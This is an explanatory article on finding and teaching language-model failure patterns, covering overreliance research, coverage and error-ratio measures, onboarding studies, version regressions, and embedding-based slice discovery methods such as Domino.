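# Teaching users where a language model fails: finding failure patterns by clustering embeddings and describing them in words

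## Overreliance, failure patterns and the four-stage teaching method

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fail on some easy questions even though they can answer some hard ones, and users often cannot predict when they will be wrong. One proposed remedy is to teach users where a model fails. Researchers test the model on a large set of questions, look for the kinds it often gets wrong, describe each kind in a sentence, and train users not to rely on the model for those questions.

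*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a hypothetical example to show that a more capable model can serve its users worse. One model can do only arithmetic. A user who notices this limit will ask it only arithmetic questions and always get right answers. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A student who sees it answer multivariable questions correctly assumes it can also do single-variable calculus, which comes earlier in the syllabus, and gets wrong answers on a problem set. A user who divides questions evenly among the three subjects gets a wrong answer a third of the time.

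In symbols, the accuracy a user actually gets from a model f is

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and h(x|f) is the probability that the user brings it question x. Ordinary testing holds h fixed. In real use h depends on what people believe about the model, and they form those beliefs from a handful of answers. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements in which a person saw how a model had answered one question and then revised, or left alone, a guess about how it would do on another. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind. When beliefs did shift, they shifted in fairly predictable ways, and where mistakes were costly those habits led to overconfidence about the largest models. In the experiments behind *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities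 to rise and fall together, and they went on expecting it after seeing evidence to the contrary.

Real failures of this kind are easy to find. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 similar questions, each with a missing or impossible requirement obscured by numbers that suggest a calculation. Of the twelve models they tested, the best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers kept the questions that made models fail, so the figure doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. It does show that a model's skill at hard mathematics is a poor guide to how it will handle everyday errands.

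Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones, which would give users some protection. Each of 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids differed by about a cent depending on whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams, which was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate odd failures as long as they can see where the failures lie. Both patterns were easy to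 see in this experiment, but a general-purpose chatbot's failure patterns are not.

A model's average score doesn't help much either. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model to a bridge with solid pylons where the model is reliable and sagging planks between them. If 2-metre spans alternate with 8-metre spans, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens every span but leaves the 80% unchanged. How far this applies to real test scores depends on how the test's questions were chosen, since a test that sampled questions the way users do would already show the higher risk. The other half of the analogy seems stronger. A walker who can see the pylons can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones,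 and so get some value from the bridge even if crossing it blind would be foolish.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting or using a model's answer when it is wrong. Underreliance means setting aside an answer that is right. Both result from a reliance decision, which is a person's choice about whether to use the model's answer for a particular input.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a state of mind. A person can rely on an answer without fully trusting it, as when someone short of time copies an answer they half doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues also use "overreliance" a little more broadly, to include giving a model a task that nobody should give it. Their examples include lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases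 that a language model had made up.

A warning about a kind of question applies to the model's right answers of that kind as well as its wrong ones, so a user who follows it loses some correct answers while avoiding errors. Whether the warning helps overall depends on how precisely it picks out the errors.

### Embeddings, clusters and regions

To find kinds of question automatically, a computer needs a measure of how alike two questions are. Embeddings provide one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, and a separate program produces it so that similar items get similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea, because each question is then a point on a sheet of paper.

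Here are a dozen school questions with illustrative positions, and illustrative marks for a model that attempted them.

| Questions | Position on the sheet | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Solve 3x + 5 = 20; 7 − 2x = 1; 4(x − 1) = 2x + 6; 9x = 6x + 12 | near (0.85, 0.15) | 3 of 4 |
| Work out 1/2 + 1/3; 3/4 − 1/6; 2/5 + 1/10; 5/8 + 1/4 | near (0.2, 0.9) | 1 of 4 |
| Find the perimeter of a 3-by-7 rectangle; a 4-by-9 rectangle; a square of side 6; a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 | near (−0.7, −0.3) | 0 of 4 |

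For example, the equation 3x + 5 = 20 might sit at (0.9, 0.1), the equation 7 − 2x = 1 at (0.8, 0.2), and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 at (0.2, 0.9). The two equations are 0.14 apart, while the first equation and the sum are 1.06 apart. Many systems use cosine similarity instead of distance, which compares the directions of two points from the origin. They multiply the points' matching coordinates, add the products, and divide the total by the product of the points' distances from the origin. A result of 1 means the points lie in the same direction. The two equations score 0.99, and the first equation and the sum score 0.32.

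Clustering sorts points into groups whose members lie closer to one another than to other points. On this sheet, it would return the three rows of the table without using the words "equation" or "fraction". A region is a group of inputs that lie close together in embedding space. For example, a circle of radius 0.2 around (0.85, 0.15) contains the four equations and nothing else. If a new question, such as solving 5x = 2x + 12, has its embedding at (0.8, 0.1), it falls inside the circle too. A warning about the region can therefore apply to questions that nobody has yet tried on the model.

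The embedding groups questions by the kind of similarity it was trained to capture, but the questions the model fails on may be similar in some other way. If one of the equations is rewritten as a story about a taxi fare, the embedding may group it with questions about money, even though the algebra is the same.

### The four stages

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) break the teaching method into four stages in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. One of their example patterns, "linear equations in one variable", can illustrate each stage.

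In Stage 1, researchers choose a model and a set of test questions with known answers, run the model, and separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) provides a suitable set of 4,900 mathematics problems, each belonging to one of 44 standards in the American school curriculum, such as the eighth-grade standard on solving linear equations in one variable. Its results also show that an overall score can hide specific weaknesses. Two small models, Gemma 7B and phi-2, scored 62% and 63% overall, but 19% and 90% on comparing two fractions. GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 92%, but ranked 22nd on pairs of simultaneous equations. At this stage, researchers have not yet named any weaknesses. If the model handles linear equations badly, most of them will be in the wrong group, but mixed in with the other questions it missed. If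 the test set contains no linear equations, no later stage can find the pattern.

In stage 2, an automatic method looks for what the wrong answers have in common and describes it in words. It either clusters embeddings and asks a language model to describe each group, or gives a language model the wrong answers directly. If it works, one of the descriptions is "linear equations in one variable". This is a failure pattern, a description in words of a kind of input on which a model often errs. The model may still answer some of these inputs correctly, and the error rate that justifies a warning depends on the use. Stringham and colleagues point out that an error in one case out of four might not merit a warning in general but could well merit one in medical diagnosis. They judge whether a group is worth teaching by its share of all the model's errors and by its ratio of wrong answers to right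 ones. They want this stage automated because a new model, or a new use for an old one, can bring new failures faster than people can catalogue them by hand.

Stage 3 turns the description into a guideline, "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable", and teaches it. Training people on a model's strengths and weaknesses before they start working with it is usually called onboarding. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the learner first tries an example with the model's answer in view and finds out whose answer was right. The learner then sees the general rule and other examples from the same region. A second pass repeats the lessons the learner got wrong.

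Stage 4 measures the effect on users. Researchers can measure team accuracy, which is how often a person working with the model ends up with the right answer, or anticipation accuracy, which is how often the person correctly judges beforehand whether the model will succeed. The two measures can give different results on our equations. A user who has learned the guideline perfectly may look at 4(x − 1) = 2x + 6, decline the model's help, and then get the algebra wrong, which counts as a failure in team accuracy even though the lesson worked.

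Early mistakes carry through to the end. Suppose Stage 2 had described the equations in the table as "mathematics questions". A user who followed that guideline would avoid all four of the model's wrong answers but also discard all eight right ones. With the accurate description and equally good teaching, the same user would avoid three wrong answers and lose one right one.

### Where the method came from

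The search for error groups comes from slice discovery, a line of research on image and text classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into fixed categories. A slice is a subset of the data that shares some attribute, such as photographs taken at night. Slice-discovery methods look for slices where the classifier does unusually badly. Several of them, including DOMINO, one of the better known, do this by clustering embeddings. Much of this work developed alongside tools for debugging models, so its natural audience was engineers who could fix the faults. Ordinary users cannot fix the model, but they can decide when not to use it, and for that they need a description of its failures that is short enough to remember.

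Research on onboarding developed separately. In 2019 Carrie Cai and colleagues studied what medical practitioners needed to be told before working with a diagnostic AI, and others later built tutorials for people judging texts with a model's help. In 2022 Mozannar and two colleagues tried a version in which participants looked at examples from regions where the AI did badly, or much better than people, and wrote their own descriptions of those regions. Only half of the participants described the regions accurately, and those who did performed significantly better afterwards. Because of that result, the 2023 method, IntegrAI, uses a language model to write the descriptions. It combines an algorithm that finds regions with one that describes them, and Stringham and colleagues credit it as the first attempt to carry out all four stages.

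Researchers have rarely tested teaching people about a model. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI and found only 10 in which any participants were told the correct answer after each case. The typical study gave people about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Teams tended to do better relative to their stronger member in the studies with feedback, but the evidence is tentative, and none of the 74 studies directly compared working with and without feedback.

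Mozannar and colleagues tested the full method with users on two tasks. Onboarding made people more accurate when they worked with an image detector that looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs, but it made no difference when they answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, a language model. Stringham and colleagues set out to explain the second result. GPT-3.5's errors may be scattered over so many small kinds of question that no pattern is worth teaching. Or there may be large patterns that the automatic descriptions miss, in which case users learned the wrong rules and better algorithms might make the method work. People may also have learned when not to rely on the model, and team accuracy was the wrong measure of that learning.

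## Which groups of errors are worth teaching

One possible reason teaching people about GPT-3.5 made no difference is that its errors are too scattered to teach. Stringham and colleagues test this with their two measures of whether a group is worth teaching, coverage and error ratio.

### Coverage and error ratio

Let W be the set of test questions that the model got wrong and C the set it got right. For a group G of questions that share some pattern,

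coverage(G) = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

The bars denote the number of questions in a set, and ∩ denotes the questions in both sets. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the group, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers within the group.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Ninety of the questions involve fractions, and the model gets 30 of those wrong and 60 right. The fractions group has a coverage of 30/200 = 0.15 and an error ratio of 30/60 = 0.5. The error ratio is easy to confuse with the error rate, which is r/(1 + r) for a ratio of r. A ratio of 0.5 therefore means the model gets one in three questions wrong, and a ratio of 1 means it gets half wrong.

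Here is the fractions group beside some other groups that the same 1,000 questions might contain.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 200 | 800 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 20% |
| "Complex problems" | 160 | 480 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Fractions | 30 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Dividing mixed numbers | 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 4.00 | 80% |

A group can have high coverage just by being large. "Complex problems" contains four fifths of the errors, yet the model does only slightly worse there than overall. A user who avoided the model on complex problems would give up 480 right answers, and would first have to decide which problems count as complex. At the other extreme, the model does very badly at dividing mixed numbers, but a user who learned this would avoid only four errors in a thousand questions.

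Even the fractions lesson helps only a little. A user who followed it perfectly would avoid 30 errors but lose 60 right answers. The model would still get 170 of the remaining 910 questions wrong, an error rate of 18.7% instead of 20%. For users to notice a difference, teaching has to cover several groups like this one, or one that is much larger or has a much higher error rate.

### How high the ratio should be

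Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran a game in *Beyond Accuracy* that shows how the cost of a wrong answer sets the cutoff. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing if they declined. Accepting every judgement in a group with c right and w wrong earns 4c − 16w cents, which is zero when w/c = 4/16. Players should therefore decline in any group where the ratio of wrong to right judgements is above 0.25.

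The same calculation works for other stakes. The break-even error ratio is the value of a right answer divided by the harm of a wrong one. A cutoff of 0.5 suits someone for whom a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does fifty times as much harm, as it might in medicine, users should be warned about a group at 0.02, or one error for every 50 right answers. This calculation is only correct if declining to use the model has no downside. In practice, people who set the model aside have to find the answer some other way, and they may not do better alone.

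Stringham and colleagues suggest either agreeing on thresholds with the people affected or measuring the effect of teaching at a range of thresholds. Testing a range would be more informative, but each threshold would require another user study.

### School subjects as ready-made groups

To find out whether any groups are worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues grouped test questions by meta-labels, the categories people had already assigned to them, instead of clustering. They flagged every category with an error ratio of at least 0.5. Some of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that labels each question by subject and that Mozannar and colleagues had used to teach people about GPT-3.5. The rest came from MathCAMPS. Mishra and colleagues split a few of its 44 school standards into parts, which gives 49 groups averaging 100 problems each.

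| Questions | Model | Groups at or above 0.5 | Share of the model's errors on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU maths | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 (every subject) | 100% |
| MMLU health | GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 | 36.7% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 37.6% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |

GPT-3.5-turbo also had groups worth teaching in physics, chemistry, law and philosophy, though not in history or biology. This is good evidence that a lack of patterns to teach was not why teaching failed on MMLU. It does not show whether an algorithm can recover the patterns without seeing the labels.

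The 100% for maths is less impressive than it looks because the five subjects contain every maths question in the set, so once they all qualify, they must cover every maths error. Together they amount to the lesson "don't use GPT-3.5-turbo for maths". This is easy to remember, and on these questions it is sound advice for anyone who minds a wrong answer more than twice as much as they value a right one. But it doesn't help a user tell one maths question from another, and it applies poorly to MathCAMPS, which stops at eighth grade and where the same model got 87% of problems right, an error ratio of 0.15. A parent who applied the MMLU lesson to a child's homework would give up nearly seven right answers for each wrong one avoided. The two tests differ in format as well as level, and either could explain the gap, but a user who hears only the word "maths" can't tell which questions the warning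 came from.

Stringham and colleagues left the MathCAMPS standard on pairs of simultaneous equations out of the analysis because accuracy on it was 0%. With no right answers, the error ratio would require dividing by zero, and they didn't want an extreme outlier to skew the results. For teaching, though, a kind of question that a model always gets wrong is the best pattern to find. GPT-4o got roughly 390 of the 4,900 problems wrong. If the missing standard is of average size, it accounts for about a quarter of those errors, more than twice the share of the one group that did qualify. But some of its "wrong" answers may have been close enough for a user's purposes, because Mishra and colleagues found that GPT-4o relied too much on decimal approximations when these equations involved fractions.

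The number of flagged labels also does not reliably show how many lessons users need. Claude 3 Opus had four qualifying groups on MathCAMPS, but all four were about arithmetic with fractions, so one sentence could cover them. Stringham and colleagues argue that learning about GPT-3.5-turbo would be a heavier burden than learning about GPT-4o, because people would need to remember five patterns instead of one. But teaching GPT-4o's one pattern would leave almost nine tenths of its errors unaddressed.

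The same group can also fall on opposite sides of the cutoff for two models with similar overall scores. On word problems about adding and subtracting fractions, Mishra and colleagues report 70% accuracy for Claude 3 Opus and 34% for Claude 3 Sonnet. The error ratios are 0.43 and 1.94, so only Sonnet's users would get a warning. But in a group of 100 problems, a measured error rate of one in three could easily be nine points too high or too low. Opus's 30% error rate is within that margin of the cutoff, so it may have fallen below by chance.

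How people use the model also affects which groups are worth teaching. GPT-4o added and subtracted fractions correctly 90% of the time when given a single problem, an error ratio of 0.11. When Mishra and colleagues asked follow-up questions that changed a number or included another fraction in the sum, and counted a success only if every answer was right, the figure fell to 61%, a ratio of 0.64. Most tests score single questions, but many people hold conversations with a chatbot, so a group that looks safe in the test may not be safe for them.

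### Patterns simple enough to learn

A group can have high coverage and a high error ratio and still be hard for a person to use. Bansal and colleagues designed their assembly-line game around this problem. They call the rule that separates an AI's right answers from its wrong ones its error boundary, and they varied how simple and consistent it was. Players couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they had to learn when to trust Marvin from feedback after each round. Each condition had 25 paid online workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying.

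Teams scored higher when Marvin's errors had a simple boundary, such as all red squares, than when Marvin failed on both red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as objects gained more visible features, because players had more possible explanations to rule out. In one game, Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. One worker learned to reject the small red ones, then lost money on small blue ones and learned about those separately. The worker seemed to realize that colour was irrelevant only after about 45 rounds.

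The consistency of the errors mattered at least as much. When Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and no others, players' choices improved over time, though noisier patterns were harder to learn. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, players barely improved, and the share making the best choice stayed near half.

Failure patterns in language models are much less clear-cut than this. Failure rates of 85% and 70% correspond to error ratios of 5.7 and 2.3, but a group can pass the 0.5 cutoff with a failure rate of 33%. Models also fail outside these groups. On MathCAMPS, 62.4% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors fall outside its five groups. The results of the game suggest that most people would not discover such patterns on their own.

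That is a reason to give them the pattern in words, which skips the stage where the worker with the blue circles got stuck, but it doesn't remove the noise. Someone who has learned to avoid the model for fractions, and then sees it get two-thirds of the fraction problems right, may reasonably wonder whether the lesson was true.

### Whether newer models' errors still form groups

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, so the results above are best read as a record of older models. When a model makes fewer errors, groups are less likely to reach a fixed cutoff. A model that scored 98% on MathCAMPS would make 98 errors. A group of average size, 100 problems, would need 34 of those errors to pass the 0.5 cutoff, so at most two such groups could qualify, and quite possibly none would. Researchers who want to teach people about such a model will need a lower cutoff, which makes sense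 where errors do serious harm, and a much larger or harder test that produces enough errors to group.

Strong models still have identifiable weak spots. Wu and colleagues selected their car-wash questions for difficulty, and Claude Opus 4.7's score on them corresponds to an error ratio of 0.82.

The clearest recent evidence that errors cluster comes from narrow technical tasks. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes filters, which are short programs that recognize bad output. For Qwen-7B, a small model writing in a language used inside compilers, three filters caught 51.7% of all errors, and the full set of 20 missed about a quarter. One of the three banned three operations that don't exist and caught 35% of the errors on its own. That single rule has a coverage of 0.35, and every output it flags is wrong. It would help a user who is reading the result but not one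 who is deciding whether to ask, because the pattern appears only in the model's answer.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue that narrowness is what makes this work. In a fixed job such as contract review, the same tasks and formats keep coming back, and so do the same failures. Across everything a chatbot might do, new kinds of failure never run out. They also propose that the number of distinct kinds found, q, grows at most with the logarithm of the number of errors examined, T:

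q ≤ A + σ ln T

Here A and σ are constants for the job. With their planning value of σ = 1.85, finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many errors, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. They calibrated this on the final counts in published lists of errors and have not tracked how new kinds turn up as errors accumulate, so it's a rule of thumb. If it is roughly right, the common patterns in a particular job can be found from relatively few errors, but the rare ones would take too many to be practical. Teaching would then suit people who use a model for one job better than people who use it for everything.

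Counts of error types need careful reading because they depend on who defines the types. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that two types account for 86.35% of failures by 14 models on a well-known programming test. One of them is AssertionError, the message a Python program typically gives when its output fails a check, so this type adds little to the fact that the answer was wrong. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) covers twelve models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. One failure category was the most frequent for every model, and the researchers concluded that this mostly reflected the classifier that had sorted the errors. School subjects are crude categories, but people assigned them before any model had answered.

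*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 7,000 errors by 83 models on 35 sets of questions and sorted them into 17 types, such as faulty logic, miscalculation and leaving out something the question required. These types have coverage but no useful error ratio, because only wrong answers can belong to them. A user can learn from them what to check in an answer, which is a different lesson from when to avoid the model. The types also show a weakness of subject labels. On three difficult tests meant to measure reasoning or knowledge, about 44% of the errors were more technical slips, such as miscalculations, miscounts and omissions. A model that gets physics questions wrong because of arithmetic slips will make the same slips in chemistry, which a warning about physics doesn't cover.

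A question's wording can matter as much as its subject. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) examines models that did well overall on questions about Scrum, a way of organizing software projects. Their errors included some on questions with restrictive wording and some on answer options that combined several claims. A user could learn to watch for both. But the analysis covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the models answered questions with these features correctly.

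How far a lesson about one model applies to others is less clear. *FailureScope* (2026) pooled 2,664 tasks and found 1,253 that were hard for leading models. It classes 836 of these as universal failures and the other 417 as tasks on which models disagreed. If that split held generally, a warning about language models in general could cover two thirds of hard questions, and only the rest would need a lesson for each model. But twelve of the study's eighteen models are open models whose results come from an archived leaderboard, so its findings apply more to past models than to present ones.

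### When the model changes

Developers update models often, and an update that fixes old errors can introduce new ones. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a companion paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), examines how this affects users. People learn from experience where a system is reliable. If the new version fails where they learned to trust the old one, the person and the AI together can do worse even though the AI alone does better. The researchers measure compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In three high-stakes domains, they found that standard training did not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors during training, though this lowers accuracy somewhat.

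Language models behave the same way. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates within four families of small open models. They call a right answer that turns wrong a negative flip, and they measure

negative flip rate = Pr(new version wrong | old version right),

which is one minus the compatibility score. In the five main updates average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 points, yet on a programming test at least 8% of the old version's right answers became wrong each time. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale and its successor chose the howler monkey.

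On multiple-choice questions, the flips were largely on questions where the old version had been less confident, and users might already be wary of those. Sheng and Lu ranked the old version's right answers by its confidence in them. On their main multiple-choice test, a flipped answer had lower confidence than an unflipped one in 74% to 84% of comparisons. On the programming test, the range was 44% to 64%, where chance is 50%.

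An update can change whether single answers are right without spoiling a lesson about the group, because fixes and new errors can cancel out, but they don't always. If an update fixes 20 of the 30 errors in the earlier group of 90 fraction questions and breaks 5 of the 60 right answers, the group now has 15 wrong answers and 75 right ones. Its error ratio has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, and a user who still follows the old warning gives up five right answers for every error avoided. Users who have stopped asking the model about fractions won't see the improvement, so whoever taught the lesson has to rerun the test on the new version and withdraw the warning.

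## Grouping a model's errors by clustering embeddings

Rerunning the test gives researchers a new list of wrong answers but doesn't show what those answers have in common. When a benchmark labels its questions by school subject, researchers can group the errors by subject. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no such labels, so researchers try to find the groups automatically by clustering embeddings.

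Researchers have to choose what to embed, which could be the question, the skill it calls for or the mistake the model made. They also have to choose how to use the errors. They can cluster every question and then measure the error rate in each cluster, or cluster only the wrong answers. Other methods use the errors during clustering to help set the boundaries between groups. IntegrAI does this too, but it looks for regions where people should change whether they rely on the model.

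### Why clustering the questions finds topics

The simplest method is k-means. The researcher picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimize the sum of the squared distances between the points and their centres.

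Suppose a model answers eight questions, four about cooking and four about travel. Two questions on each topic require converting units, such as cups to millilitres or miles to kilometres, and the model gets those four wrong and the rest right. The questions' embeddings mostly reflect the topic and only weakly reflect whether a conversion is needed.

| Questions | Position | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
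| Two about cooking, no conversion | (0, 0) | both right |
| Two about cooking, with conversion | (0, 2) | both wrong |
| Two about travel, no conversion | (10, 0) | both right |
| Two about travel, with conversion | (10, 2) | both wrong |

With two clusters, the questions can split by topic or by conversion. In a split by topic, every question lies 1 unit from its centre, and the squared distances add up to 8. In a split by conversion, every question lies 5 units from its centre, and the total is 200. K-means therefore favours the split by topic, into "cooking" and "travel". The model gets half of each group wrong, the same as its error rate on all eight questions, so neither group is useful as a warning.

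Asking for four clusters would separate the wrong answers from the right ones, but it would also separate cooking conversions from travel conversions. That is manageable with two topics, but with twenty, the errors would be split evenly among twenty groups, and someone would have to notice that all of them had the same problem.

Another idea is to give each question an extra coordinate, 1 if the model got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. Here this only raises the total for the topic split from 8 to 10, while the total for the conversion split stays at 200. Multiplying the extra coordinate by a weight w makes the topic total 8 + 2w², which passes 200 only when w is about 10. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried something similar with image classifiers, adding a measure of how wrong each prediction was to the image's embedding. This often failed to find the groups where the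 classifier did badly, probably because the other coordinates outweighed the extra one. Too large a weight is no better, because the clustering then just separates right answers from wrong ones, which the researchers had already done.

### Domino: fitting embeddings and errors together

Eyuboglu and colleagues instead propose Domino, a method that looks for slices of data on which a classifier performs poorly. One of their examples is a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a visible drain is a strong clue, and classifiers trained on such X-rays have learned to rely on it. They often make mistakes on X-rays without drains, and a missed collapse in an untreated patient can be fatal.

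Domino embeds each image with a model that learned from images and text together. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its matching text similar embeddings. The reasoning is that people write about things they notice and have names for, so distances in such an embedding should follow concepts that a person would recognize. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained equivalent models on X-rays and on EEGs (recordings of electrical activity in the brain), paired with doctors' reports.

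The clustering step assumes that each image belongs to one of 25 hidden groups. Each group has a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, a set of probabilities for the true label, and another set for the classifier's prediction. Domino chooses all of these to make the following quantity, called the log-likelihood, as large as possible:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its true label, ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction, and Sⱼ means that the image belongs to group j. The formula measures how probable the whole data set would be if the groups were as described. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each group and updating each group's properties to match its likely members.

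The weight γ (gamma) sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. At γ = 0, Domino would ignore them and group images by similarity alone. Suppose a bird detector reports a bird in a photograph of empty sky. In group A, 90% of the images contain no bird and the detector reports a bird in 90% of them, so most are false alarms. In group B both figures are 50%. If the groups are equally large and the photograph's embedding is 50 times as likely under B, the photograph goes to B when γ = 0. The label and prediction together are (0.9 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 3.24 times as likely under A. At γ = 1 the odds are still about 15 to 1 for B. At γ = 10 the factor becomes 3.24¹⁰, or about 127,000, and the odds are about 2,500 to 1 for A.

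Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They advise lowering it if the groups look incoherent and raising it if the classifier doesn't do badly on them. This is sensible advice for an engineer who can look at the groups and try again, but it requires someone to judge by eye whether a group makes sense.

Domino then keeps the groups in which the label probabilities and the prediction probabilities differ most. In group A, for example, 10% of the images contain a bird but the detector reports a bird in 90% of them. This measure would miss a group made up half of false alarms and half of missed birds, because the label and prediction probabilities would be equal even though every prediction was wrong. The high γ makes such mixed groups less likely, as does the starting point, where almost all of a group's images share the same combination of label and prediction. Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried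 starting from k-means clusters of the embeddings, but the resulting groups mixed errors with correct predictions.

Domino builds on Spotlight, a method that Greg d'Eon and colleagues published a year earlier. Spotlight searches embedding space for the round region where the classifier's average loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) is highest, then repeats the search to find more regions. Each region must hold a minimum share of the data, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set at 2% on the advice of Spotlight's developers. Without a minimum, the region could shrink to a handful of the worst mistakes. Spotlight uses only the loss, which doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses, so one region may contain both.

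### How well Domino finds known weaknesses

To test a method like this, researchers need to know where the classifier is weak before they start. Eyuboglu and colleagues made 1,235 settings from photographs, X-rays and EEGs by altering the training data in ways that tend to cause weaknesses. They kept a setting only if the classifier's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the affected slice.

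| Kind of slice | Cause of the weakness | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The label tends to occur with something irrelevant, such as a chest drain | 706 |
| Noisy label | Up to 30% of a subgroup's training labels are wrong | 327 |
| Rare | A subgroup makes up only 1% to 10% of its class | 202 |

Domino identified 36% of the weaknesses that the researchers had set up, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some of the misses may be less serious than they look, because a trained classifier can also have weak spots that nobody labelled, and Domino may have found one of those instead. To check, the researchers simulated classifiers whose errors outside the chosen slice were random. Scores were often higher on these classifiers, although the simulated weaknesses also tended to be more severe.

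The scoring is also lenient because the researchers mainly report precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the true slice. A group can score perfectly if those ten images are right, even when the slice contains thousands. That may be enough for an engineer who needs a hint about what is going wrong. It is less useful for teaching, because precision-at-10 doesn't measure how much of the slice the group covers, which matters there.

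The case for embeddings learned with text is also weaker than Domino's overall result suggests. On photographs with simulated classifiers, CLIP embeddings gave an average precision-at-10 of 0.57, 9 points better than BiT, which learned from images alone. With real trained classifiers, the two did equally well, and both beat the classifier's internal representation of the image, which earlier methods had often used, by nearly 15 points. Text helped more on EEGs with simulated classifiers, raising the average from 0.53 to 0.70. A good general-purpose embedding therefore seems to matter, but for ordinary photographs it may not need to be learned with text.

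The mixture model made a larger difference. On photographs with rare or noisy-label slices, it reached an average score of 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method using the same embeddings. On correlation slices in photographs, however, it scored lower than a baseline that doesn't use embeddings. That baseline returns the four cells of the classifier's confusion matrix as groups, sorting examples by whether the true answer was yes or no and whether the classifier predicted yes or no.

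A classifier that depends entirely on chest drains will report a collapsed lung whenever an X-ray shows a drain. Its errors are then exactly the X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung, or the reverse. Those X-rays are the correlation slice, so listing the errors is enough to find it. More than half of the 1,235 settings are of this kind, so an average over all of them partly reflects the mix of settings the researchers chose.

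A cell of the confusion matrix doesn't help a user, though. A person deciding whether to believe a reported collapse can't check whether it is a false alarm without knowing the diagnosis. Domino has a milder version of the same problem. It uses the true label both to find the groups and to assign images to them, but a user has to recognize the group from the image alone. Domino matches each group to a phrase to make this easier, but Eyuboglu and colleagues left controlled studies with people to future work.

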